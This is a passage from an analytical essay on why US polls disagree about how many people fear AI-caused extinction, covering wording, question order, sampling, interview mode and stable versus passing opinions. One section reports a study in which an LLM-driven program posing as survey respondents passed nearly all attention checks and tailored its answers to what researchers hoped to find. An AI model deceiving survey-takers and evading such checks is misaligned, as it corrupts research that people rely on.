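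The results by age support this kind of explanation. General concern about extinction was 62% among adults under 30 and 29% among those aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons didn't differ by age, so it must have been around two thirds in both groups. The gap between the two concerns was therefore about 4 points among the younger adults and about 37 among the older ones. A general weakness in reasoning about probability should have affected both groups. Many of the older respondents had lived through the Cold War, so the words "nuclear weapons" probably meant something particular to them.

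YouGov also concluded more broadly that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to express concern. The results for nuclear weapons fit that conclusion well, but the results for AI hardly fit it at all. Concern about AI was only 3 points higher than general concern, and the two were almost the same in the youngest group (60% and 62%) and the oldest (30% and 29%).

The general question might have produced a much higher number if YouGov had asked it last, after people had considered nine dangers. But a question about AI ending humanity already mentions the danger, so an earlier question about AI can't do much to remind people of it. That may be why the new context made so little difference to the answers to that question.

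### What came just before the key questions

YouGov's toplines make a useful comparison because the questions before the extinction item ranged from two to dozens:

| Poll | Question | What came just before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Apr 3, 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | AI overtaking human intelligence; letter citing "profound risks" | 46% |
| YouGov, June 2023 | Agreement that extinction from AI should be a global priority | Three questions on AI-generated images | 55% |
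| YouGov, Mar 2025 | Concern that AI will end the human race | Fifteen possible harms from AI; jobs lost to AI | 37% |
| YouGov, Apr 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | Ten of the same fifteen harms; conscious AI; legal responsibility for harmful content; deadly force | 45% |

The lowest figure came after one of the most worrying sets of questions. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people rated their concern about fifteen possible results of AI, including deepfakes, the manipulation of human behaviour and the creation of harmful weapons. Most people were concerned about each one, and 85% were concerned about deepfakes. One question later, only 37% were concerned about the end of the human race.

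The list of harms may even have lowered that figure, because extinction could have seemed far-fetched to respondents who had just been thinking about dangers that already exist. Of these respondents, 58% were "very concerned" about deepfakes and 14% about extinction. But YouGov used the same harms in April 2026 and found 45%. If the list lowered both figures by the same amount, then either concern had risen or the later questions pushed the figure back up.

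Even a topline doesn't give the full context. YouGov often combines questions on unrelated subjects in one survey and publishes only some of them. The March 2025 topline omits 103 questions, and the April 2026 topline omits 55. Some respondents may have answered questions about war or the economy just before the ones about AI, and the topline wouldn't show it.

AIPI and Quinnipiac produced the highest figures, but their press releases don't show which questions people heard first. Quinnipiac's release groups results by subject, and AIPI's lists the findings it wanted to publicise. Neither order necessarily matches the questionnaire. Both surveys also covered other dangers and the need for safeguards. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% said it was important to establish guardrails for AI.

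One Quinnipiac result is mild evidence against a strong effect. The share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between its March and September polls. If the September questions had made people unusually fearful, that share might have risen.

The 15-point gap between AIPI's and YouGov's results on the extinction-priority statement is the best candidate for a large order effect. YouGov presented the statement after questions about AI-generated pictures, ending with whether respondents had ever used a website to make one. AIPI's survey was mostly about dangers and policies. If interviewing voters accounts for about 3 of the 15 points, as the Demand Progress poll suggests, then context and any other differences between the surveys account for the remaining 12 or so.

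An effect of that size is plausible for this statement. In June, 27% of YouGov's respondents were unsure about it, and people without a firm view are the easiest to influence. If a little under half of them agreed after reading about AI's dangers, they would account for all 12 points. Far fewer people were unsure about YouGov's concern question, so context would probably change fewer answers to it.

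### Could context explain the widest gaps?

Judging by the American replications and YouGov's polls, the questions before an item on AI catastrophe probably change the result by less than 10 points. That is too little to explain a gap like the one between The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73%. Even if earlier questions had raised Quinnipiac's figure by 10 points and lowered The Argument's by 10, a 26-point gap would remain. Earlier questions could explain much of a smaller gap, such as the 9 points between YouGov's April 2023 and March 2025 results.

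YouGov may already have the data for a better test. In its April 2026 survey, each person rated ten of the fifteen harms, chosen at random, so about two thirds of respondents were asked about AI being used to create harmful weapons shortly before the extinction question. Because the selection was random, comparing their answers with those of the other respondents would isolate the effect of the earlier question. The margin of error on that comparison would be about 8 points, so one survey could detect only a large effect, but repeating the design in later surveys would narrow the margin at almost no cost.

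## Do opt-in online panels give higher numbers than random samples?

Opt-in panels can't be the main reason some polls find so much fear of AI, because the Quinnipiac University Poll got one of the highest figures, 73%, by dialling telephone numbers at random. The panels still warrant caution, because most polls on AI catastrophe use them and researchers have found opt-in polls that greatly exaggerated how many young Americans hold extreme or bizarre beliefs.

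### How people end up in a poll

Quinnipiac buys randomly generated phone numbers, so it can reach people with unlisted numbers. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, its interviewers call landlines and cell phones and try every unanswered number at least three times. In January 2023, 569 of the Monmouth University Poll's 805 respondents came from random dialling, 152 from a list of numbers, and 84 from a pool of people who had answered earlier Monmouth polls.

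Other pollsters invite randomly chosen households to join a panel, usually working from a list of home addresses, and then survey the same people repeatedly. Nobody can join without an invitation, so these panels also produce probability samples, even though most members answer online.

Anyone can volunteer for an opt-in panel. People typically find one through banner ads or social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. They earn the same money or points for a survey whether or not they answer carefully, so some may rush through without reading the questions. Pew Research Center also suspects that some falsely claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions and earn the reward.

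Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample either, because most people pollsters call don't take part. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which makes the results less precise. Monmouth's poll of 805 people had a margin of error of 5.7 points, while an unweighted random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.5. This implies a design effect of about 2.7, so the poll was only as precise as an unweighted sample of about 300 people. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported a margin of 3.3 points for its March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, equivalent to an unweighted sample of about 880.

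People who volunteer for online surveys could be either more or less afraid of AI than everyone else. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found that 36% of those who relied on technology a great deal were worried about AI's threat to human existence, compared with 56% of those who didn't rely on it at all. An online panel with too many heavy technology users would have understated the worry. By 2023, however, YouGov was finding more concern among frequent users of AI tools than among people who never used them, so the same imbalance might have overstated it.

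### How accurate are opt-in samples?

Pollsters can test a sample by asking questions whose answers are known from government data. Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples in June and July 2021. It interviewed 29,937 adults, about 5,000 per sample, to limit the effect of chance.

Pew then compared the weighted results with official statistics on 28 subjects, including voting, health, work and family life. Suppose 60% of adults voted and 40% didn't, but a sample shows 66% and 34%. Both figures are off by 6 points, so the average absolute error for voting is 6 points. Pew averaged this error across the 28 subjects. The result was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels, so Pew titled its summary *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

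These results don't show that opt-in polls exaggerate fear of AI. Absolute errors don't show whether a figure was too high or too low, and there are no official statistics on fear of extinction to check the polls against. The errors are also small compared with the gaps between AI polls. Even an error of 12 points, twice the opt-in average, would explain only about a quarter of the 46-point gap between The Argument's poll and Quinnipiac's.

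Opt-in companies also differ from one another. In 2016, Pew compared nine opt-in samples with its own panel, and YouGov reported that its sample was the most accurate of the nine. YouGov has an interest in that result, but the finding matters here because YouGov did the interviewing for many polls on AI.

YouGov's record in elections is less relevant. According to *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded in 2013 that opt-in samples had often done well in election polling, but that evidence of their accuracy on other subjects was less clear. Election pollsters can weight by how people voted last time, which strongly predicts how they will vote next time, but pollsters measuring fear of AI have nothing comparable to weight by.

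### False answers matter most when few people hold a belief

In December 2023, The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains why this result, which became international news, was almost certainly wrong. When Pew put an identically worded statement to a random sample, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed (*Researchers use online opt-in surveys all the time. Should they?*, 2024).

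Pew had already tested for false answers in February 2022, when it asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine. Among those under 30, 12% said they were, though the true share rounds to zero. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes that both results fit a wider pattern in which many of the young and Hispanic respondents in opt-in samples answer insincerely.

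A little arithmetic shows why the damage is greatest for rare beliefs. Let p be the share of sincere respondents who hold a belief, e the share of the sample that answers carelessly, and q the share of careless respondents who happen to choose the answer that counts. The published result is then

(1 − e)p + eq

so careless answers change it by e(q − p). Suppose 5% of the sample answers a yes-or-no question at random, so half of them say yes:

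| Share of sincere respondents who say yes | Result if 5% answer at random | Result if 5% always say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 52.5% |

Random answers raise the 10% result to 12% but leave the 50% result unchanged, because they pull every figure towards 50%. People who always say yes raise both results, but they raise the result for the rare belief more. To turn Pew's 3% into The Economist's 20%, about 17.5% of the young respondents would have to agree with everything. That is a large share, but not far above the 12% who claimed to be qualified to operate a submarine.

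By the same formula, a few people clicking at random would hardly change the totals in two polls on AI. YouGov's question had five answers, including "not sure", and two of them count as concerned, so people clicking at random would choose one of those two 40% of the time. If 5% of respondents did this, a true figure of 46% would become 45.7%. AIPI's July 2023 question had three worried answers out of four, so random clicking would produce 75%, almost exactly what AIPI reported.

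Rethink Priorities' figure of 9% for extinction within ten years is more sensitive to careless answers. If 5% of its respondents answered at random and half of those chose a counted answer, the true figure would be about 7%. Careless answers therefore distort the results more in polls that find little fear, and correcting for them would widen the gap between pollsters.

Opt-in polls can also be badly wrong about common opinions. WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, reported that 48% of young adults in an opt-in poll wanted abortion to be illegal or legal only in special circumstances. Pew found that 26% of that age group opposed legal abortion, and an AP-NORC poll found 27%. The answer options may not have been equivalent, but random clicking can't explain much of the 22-point gap with Pew. If half of the people clicking at random chose a restrictive answer, they would have to make up more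 than 90% of the sample to produce that gap.

### Are the worried young people real?

False answers are concentrated among respondents who say they are under 30, the age group in which YouGov also found the most concern about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, concern fell with age from 60% to 30%, while in Monmouth's random sample, worry rose with age from 46% to 61%.

YouGov found about as large an age gap in concern about an alien invasion as in concern about AI, which looks suspicious. Young people who rushed through the survey or answered for fun could have produced both gaps. But YouGov found no age gap in concern about nuclear weapons or world war. If many young respondents had affirmed everything, they should have raised young people's figures for those threats too, unless sincere young people were less worried about war than their elders.

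Insincere answers also can't account for the difference from Monmouth. To raise concern among the young from 46% to 60%, about a quarter of them would have had to answer yes to everything, twice the share who made the submarine claim. The difference is larger among older people, for whom YouGov's figure is 31 points lower than Monmouth's, and fake young respondents can't lower that figure. The age brackets and wording differ between the polls, but the contrast more likely comes from who joins an online panel or from talking to an interviewer. An older person who takes internet surveys for points may well be more relaxed about computers than one who answers a phone poll.

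### Respondents that aren't people

Attention checks like AIPI's catch careless humans fairly easily. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that such checks no longer keep out software. He built a program around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and had it take surveys. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It kept its invented age, education and background consistent from one question to the next, and wrote answers that suited that level of education.

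Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from before the 2024 presidential election. Each fake response would have cost about five cents.

A few fake responses can change which candidate leads an election poll because elections are close. Moving a poll on AI catastrophe from one end of the range to the other would take many more. Suppose that 1,100 real people answer YouGov's question and 46% of them are concerned. To raise that to 73%, an attacker would have to add about 1,100 fake people, all of them concerned, which would make half the sample fake. Even raising it by 4 points, to 50%, would take 88.

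People who use programs to fill in surveys for the payment have no reason to push the results in either direction. Their programs would give answers that seemed typical of the person they were imitating, and nobody knows whether that would raise or lower reported concern about AI. Westwood found that his program could also infer what result a researcher hoped for and give answers that supported it. A program might therefore give answers that show fear of AI in a survey full of questions about its dangers.

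The timing suggests that automated respondents are not a major cause of the disagreement. AIPI announced its 76% in 2023, when programs that could answer surveys were much cruder. YouGov's figure was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023. If a growing number of automated respondents had inflated it, it should have risen over that period, unless real people had become less worried at the same time.

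### Which polls used random samples?

The pollsters' descriptions of their methods make most of the polls on AI catastrophe easy to classify:

| Poll | Sample | Interviews | What it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, Jan 2023 | Probability | Phone | Worry about a threat to human existence | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, May 2023 | Probability | Phone | Whether AI endangers or benefits humanity | 54% |
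| Quinnipiac, Sept 2026 | Probability | Phone | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, 2023–2026 | Opt-in | Online | Concern about the end of the human race | 36–46% |
| AIPI/YouGov, July 2023 | Opt-in | Online | Concern about a threat to human existence | 76% of voters |
| Yahoo/YouGov, Oct 2025 | Opt-in | Online | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Probably opt-in | Online | Agreement that AI could risk humankind's future | 61% |
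| Rethink Priorities, Apr 2023 | Probably opt-in | Online | Likelihood of extinction within 10 or 50 years | 9% or 22% |

It is less certain which type of sample Reuters/Ipsos used. *Poll: 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity's future* (2023) reports that the survey took place online and had a "credibility interval" of 2 points. Ipsos uses that term instead of "margin of error" when it hasn't drawn a random sample. Rethink Priorities recruited people for its later AI surveys through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and probably did the same in April. The published summaries of The Argument's and Politico's polls don't show which type of sample each poll used.

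Opt-in panels do not consistently show more fear of AI than random samples. All three probability samples found a majority worried, including 73% in Quinnipiac's, while concern about the end of the human race has never exceeded 46% in YouGov's opt-in panel. The lowest figures in the table also come from online polls.

The highest figure, AIPI's 76%, comes from an opt-in panel, but YouGov's poll of the same panel three months earlier, in April, found 46%. The Florida radio station WIOD credited AIPI's results to YouGov alone in *Poll* (2023), so a listener who remembered the April poll might have thought that fear had risen sharply.

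The table doesn't rule out an effect from opt-in recruitment. All the telephone polls in it asked about danger or a threat, and no pollster in it asked a random sample YouGov's question about the end of the human race. The differences in wording and answer options would hide a 5-point effect on concern in either direction.

### Two random samples that didn't ask

Two research centres with probability panels polled Americans about AI in 2026 and could have supplied the missing comparison. One is AP-NORC, run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

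Neither that release nor the Associated Press's own article, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports a question about extinction. The article does describe the risk that powerful models could escape control and hurt humanity as an increasingly pressing concern. But a person can want AI under human control because of faulty medical software or self-driving trucks, so the answers don't show how many people have escaping models in mind.

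The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed its panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The AI questions from both surveys, all listed in the topline, cover topics such as jobs, privacy, children's safety, data centers and utility bills, but not extinction or any other catastrophe.

Annenberg's results can still be compared with YouGov's on milder worries, because YouGov asked similar questions that spring. Annenberg found that 29% of adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI, 41% were not worried, and 30% weren't working, so about 41% of workers were worried. YouGov's figure for workers in April was 36%, although its question also mentioned pay cuts. If opt-in panels attracted unusually fearful people, YouGov's figure should have been higher than Annenberg's.

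On AI's overall effect, YouGov's figure was slightly higher than Annenberg's. In YouGov's poll, 46% expected AI to harm society, while 42% of Annenberg's respondents expected a negative impact on the United States over ten years. Chance could explain either difference. The two comparisons suggest that opt-in panels and random samples give similar results on fear of AI when the questions are similar, at least for ordinary harms.

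Weighting may help explain why. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists weighting by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, much the same traits that YouGov uses.

### The same question from different pollsters

The most direct way to find a house effect is to compare pollsters who asked the same question. Conjointly asked YouGov's extinction question and got a similar result, which is reassuring about YouGov's panel. But it is weak evidence about opt-in panels in general, because Conjointly also surveys people online and probably relied on volunteers too. If all such panels attract the same kind of person, their results will share the same bias.

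Three organisations put the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction to the public:

| Organisation | Who answered | Recruitment | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Adults | Prolific | 59% | 26% |
| YouGov, June 2023 | Adults | YouGov's panel | 55% | 18% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | Voters | YouGov's panel | 70% | not given here |

We can't learn much about the effect of recruitment from AIPI's higher result, because it came from the same panel as YouGov's. If AIPI always surrounded the statement with questions about AI's dangers and always got a higher figure, that would be a house effect in the strict sense, but one poll isn't enough to establish this.

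The 4-point gap between Rethink Priorities and YouGov is a better estimate of the effect of recruitment. After allowing for weighting, its margin of error is also about 4 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 8. When the two organisations asked about a six-month pause in AI development and presented arguments from both sides, support was 9 points lower in Rethink Priorities' poll. The gap therefore doesn't seem to reflect a consistent lean, since a panel with too many people afraid of AI should have scored higher on both questions.

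Rethink Priorities' own results differed by as much as the gap between it and YouGov, even though it recruited both samples from Prolific. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31% of 1,101 new participants disagreed with the same statement, 5 points more than before. Rethink Priorities warns against comparing the two figures because it didn't weight the new sample to match the population. Skipping the weighting may have been enough to cause the difference.

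The new respondents also explained their answers. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to ranking AI alongside nuclear war. Only 23% of those who disagreed, or about 7% of the whole sample, wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction. A house effect on this statement might therefore reflect different views about climate change or nuclear war as much as different levels of fear.

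### Talking to an interviewer

All the random samples in the table were interviewed by telephone, and all the opt-in samples answered online. Differences between their results could therefore come from how people were recruited, how they were asked the questions, or both. Online questionnaires usually list "not sure" among the answers, while Monmouth's and Quinnipiac's interviewers record it only when someone volunteers it.

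People may also overstate their fear to a live interviewer to avoid sounding indifferent to human survival, or understate it because they don't want to tell a stranger that they fear a robot uprising. The polls on AI don't show which effect is stronger.

Some respondents decline to answer even when a poll offers no "not sure" option. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 13% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 12% gave none on whether humans or AI agents worried them more. Only about 2% gave no opinion on the threat to human survival. Respondents clearly knew they could decline to answer, but nearly all of them could say how concerned they felt about that threat.

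Two polls about jobs used the same type of sample but different interview modes, so comparing them is a way to examine the effect of mode. In March 2026, 70% of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll told interviewers that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. Three months later, Pew Research Center asked a similar question that listed "not sure" as an answer, and 71% expected fewer jobs.

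| Answer | Quinnipiac, by phone, Mar 2026 | Pew, "not sure" offered, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 70% | 71% |
| More jobs | 7% | 5% |
| Not much difference | 18% | 10% |
| Not sure or no answer | about 5% | about 15% |

Listing "not sure" seems to have drawn people away from the middle answer rather than the pessimistic one. The questions differed, since Pew asked about the next twenty years, and opinion may have shifted between the polls. But if telephone interviews generally made people sound more pessimistic about AI, Quinnipiac's figure for jobs should have been higher than Pew's.

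A concern scale has no middle answer, so people who would choose "not sure" online have to give a different answer on the phone. In April 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents were unsure whether they were concerned about AI ending the human race. If an interviewer had led all of them to express concern, YouGov's figure would have been 63% instead of 45%, still 10 points below Quinnipiac's. If most of them had said "not so concerned", the closest to a neutral answer, YouGov's figure would hardly have changed.

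## Do the answers reflect settled beliefs?

Many respondents may have had no opinion on a subject as remote as human extinction until a pollster asked for one. The earlier sections assumed that respondents already had real opinions, which wording, scale, context and sampling can distort. Americans seem to hold fairly stable views about AI in general, but their views on extinction look less stable, and many people probably work out an answer from how they feel about AI overall.

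### Reporting an opinion or building one

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on the idea that people answer survey questions by reporting opinions they already hold. He used a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

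Suppose that a share s of people hold a firm opinion and everyone else picks one of two sides at random. The share who take the same side twice is then

s + (1 − s) / 2

Setting this equal to 0.65 gives s = 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a real opinion. The others would have no view but answer anyway, and political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply, used the same interviews to reject this conclusion, arguing that answers can vary over time without being random. Someone with a real but weak attitude in favour of foreign aid might support it in one interview and oppose it in the next after reading about a corrupt project.

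Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, instead assumed that most people have mixed feelings about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind first. In their model, a respondent has no single opinion to report, but the answer isn't random because it depends on the ideas that person has picked up.

A little arithmetic shows why this predicts large wording effects on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose that m ideas about AI come to mind, a share w of them worrying, and that the respondent answers according to one of them, picked at random. If the question itself supplies one more worrying idea, the chance of a worried answer rises from w to

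(mw + 1) / (m + 1)

With w = 0.4, the chance rises from 40% to 46% if the person has nine ideas in mind, and to 70% if they have only one. A pollster's phrasing will therefore have little effect on the answers of people who have thought a lot about AI, but will largely determine the answers of people who have hardly thought about it.

This account fits Yahoo's poll well, since many respondents said two seemingly opposed statements about AI were both likely. But the alarming quotation that YouGov tested in April 2023 probably moved answers on pausing AI by only about 4 points, which looks more like the case with nine ideas than the case with one.

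### Expecting extinction without ranking it

A sincere belief that humanity will probably go extinct ought to affect a person's other priorities. Jain found little sign of this in The Argument's poll. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't rank AI as important.

About 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of all voters both expected it and put AI in their top two issues. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 4 in 73, or between 5% and 6%, of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, and the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. Even so, voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

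One explanation is that many of the 27% didn't believe it deeply. They considered the idea because they were asked about it, "likely" seemed a reasonable answer, and they didn't think about it again.

But people can also believe in a danger and give it a low priority because they feel unable to affect it. Voters who can list only two top issues may choose problems that politicians could plausibly fix before the next election. Someone who expects extinction in two hundred years could also sensibly rank food prices first.

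Some evidence suggests that people feel powerless. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes research in the United States and four European countries in which respondents saw AI as something that happens to them. When Slingshot Strategies asked Americans about losing jobs to AI, a minority said the process was already too far along to stop. But Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 79% of registered voters felt they controlled technology and 20% felt it controlled them. These findings are compatible, because someone can feel in charge of their phone but have no say in what AI companies build.

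Powerlessness is a less convincing explanation for people who know of a remedy they like. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development, which means many Americans can at least imagine a government acting, though they may doubt that it will. A pollster could test the explanation by asking people who expect extinction whether the government could prevent it. If powerlessness explains the low ranking, those who say yes should rank AI much higher than those who say no.

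Jain suspects that opinion could harden quickly if the danger became real, and compares AI to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. In a milder example from the same AI poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. If Jain is right, the 27% have a real but dormant worry. But most people had long held a view on abortion, so the comparison may exaggerate how much latent opinion there is on AI.

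### Extinction as a reason to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people, using eighteen messages on six themes. Each person answered fifteen questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

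This method only ranks messages against each other. If everyone were terrified of extinction but slightly more moved by danger to children, existential risk could still come last. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe in the danger. Each theme had only three messages, so its result also depends heavily on how those messages were written. One message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

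Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first reason can't fully explain the results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than those about existential risk. This difference supports the second reason, since people have seen pictures of Hiroshima but nobody has seen an AI take over the world. One would also expect it if few ideas about extinction from AI come readily to mind.

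A smaller study by Travis M., *What's scaring people about AI?*, supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated sixteen worries about AI after reading a description of each. The description of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, ended by mentioning the possible extinction of all life on Earth. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, below worries about students and artists passing off AI's work as their own, though many of the middle ranks were too close to separate. Its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned".

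### Interviewing the same people twice

Converse's method is the most direct way to tell a settled view from a passing one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did something similar with AI by having 1,241 adults answer both of its 2026 surveys. It published the correlation between people's first and second answers, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second.

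For comparison, *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, reports the same measure for 3,712 people who twice answered a government survey question about how much financial risk they would take.

| Question | Time between interviews | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person uses AI | About 4 months | 0.66 |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years | About 4 months | 0.64 |
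| How much the person has heard about AI | About 4 months | 0.56 |
| New data centers nearby | About 4 months | 0.55 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | 2 years | 0.47 |

Expectations about AI's impact were nearly as stable as answers to a factual question about how often people used it. If everyone either had a fixed view or answered at random, with both groups equally spread across the answers, the correlation would equal the share with a fixed view. On those assumptions, about 64% would have a fixed view of AI's impact, more than twice the 30% implied by Converse's example. The four-month gap makes views of AI look more stable in this comparison, because people had less time to change their minds or forget what they said.

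The same correlation could also arise if everyone had a real leaning but expressed it imprecisely. The size of the changes helps to separate these possibilities. On the financial question, 41% of people chose a different answer the second time, but only 7.5% moved two or more levels on the four-level scale. That is 18% of those who changed, whereas half would have moved that far if people had picked evenly at random. Most of those who changed apparently had a rough position and wavered around it, and the same may be true of opinions on AI.

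A low correlation doesn't always mean that people are guessing, either. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the two interviews. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes protests in dozens of states and a halt to permits for large centers in New York and Texas. Many people had a reason to change their minds. The share expecting AI to harm the country fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%.

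Answers about extinction are probably less stable than these. Converse found that people changed sides more often on questions further from daily life. Their opinions on foreign policy generally shifted more than their opinions on jobs or school desegregation. Nobody has experience of human extinction, whereas almost everyone can draw on some experience when asked whether AI will help or harm the country.

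### What stable totals can and can't show

YouGov got the same total in both of its April 2023 polls. That is evidence against the idea that people's answers swing with the questions around them, but it doesn't show that individuals have settled beliefs. Many of them could be answering more or less at random, since a thousand people tossing coins would also produce nearly the same total every time.

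Differences between groups are better evidence, because random answers would give every group the same result. In both April polls, YouGov found that young people were much more concerned than older people. In Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, 53% and then 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 32% and 30% of those aged 65 and over.

These patterns are less consistent across different questions. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports a Rethink Priorities survey from early 2025 in which older people agreed more than younger ones that AI poses significant danger. Monmouth had also found more worry among older people. The link between AI use and concern is just as inconsistent. YouGov found more concern among frequent users in 2023, but in Annenberg's summer interviews 54% of non-users expected AI to harm the country,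 compared with 29% of heavy users. Either the two questions measure different attitudes or the kind of person who uses AI changed a great deal in three years. Travis M. found that age didn't predict concern at all, and that a dozen traits together explained only 8% of the differences between people.

The 19-point rise in concern about extinction among liberals is the hardest result to explain if respondents were only guessing. Guesses don't rise steadily within one ideological group. Liberals' views changed in some way, but their estimate of the odds of extinction may not have. They may have come to dislike AI companies, or the government's closeness to those companies, and given gloomier answers to any question about AI.

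Elsey and Moss found a pattern that supports this reading. Some of their respondents rated their agreement with two statements, one that AI poses significant danger and one that put practical problems such as biased algorithms ahead of speculative harms. People who agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other. The statements are in tension, so people with a worked-out position should have tended to accept one and reject the other. The researchers suspect that both answers reflect a broad tendency to worry about AI. That tendency could be quite stable, as Annenberg's interviews suggest, while a person's answer about extinction depends on the question.

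### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Two people can also give different answers because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 American adults in October 2025. Respondents said whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical devices, and some had imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

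Their answers depended heavily on whose life they had considered:

| What the respondent considered | Share of sample | More benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven concludes that the frame determined the answer. If so, a question that made everyone think about society would cut agreement from 50% to about 31%, a larger effect than most of the wording differences in earlier sections had. But the interviewer asked for explanations only after people had answered. Those who already disliked AI may have cited jobs and privacy because these are the obvious complaints.

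A question about human extinction is at least clearly about everyone, not the respondent's own convenience, but it can still leave people unsure which AI to imagine. People who picture a machine cleverer than any scientist may find extinction more plausible than those who picture today's chatbots. YouGov asked simply about "AI", while Quinnipiac asked about future AI and Politico about advanced AI. Those wordings encourage people to picture the cleverer machine, which could be one more reason why both polls got higher figures.

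### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and one comment could count under several headings:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of all 1,101 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
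| Humans will stay in control | 9% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | 2% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% | 1% |

Many of these are recognisable arguments. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% to 28%). They often named climate change, which fits what they tend to care about. One person complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message, and concluded that disaster wasn't close.

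The people who said "not yet" may have a settled view and still answer differently once AI improved. They made up only about 7% of the sample, so even if they all switched, agreement would rise by at most about 7 percentage points.

People who agreed wrote less detailed comments. Rethink Priorities didn't formally sort these comments, but noticed that many just repeated that AI was risky. People who agreed may therefore have thought less about their answers than those who disagreed, although people also naturally write more when rejecting a statement than when accepting it. Rethink Priorities warns that people may invent reasons afterwards for an answer they gave for other reasons, so even an articulate comment doesn't prove that the respondent had a view before the survey.

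### How far do arguments move people?

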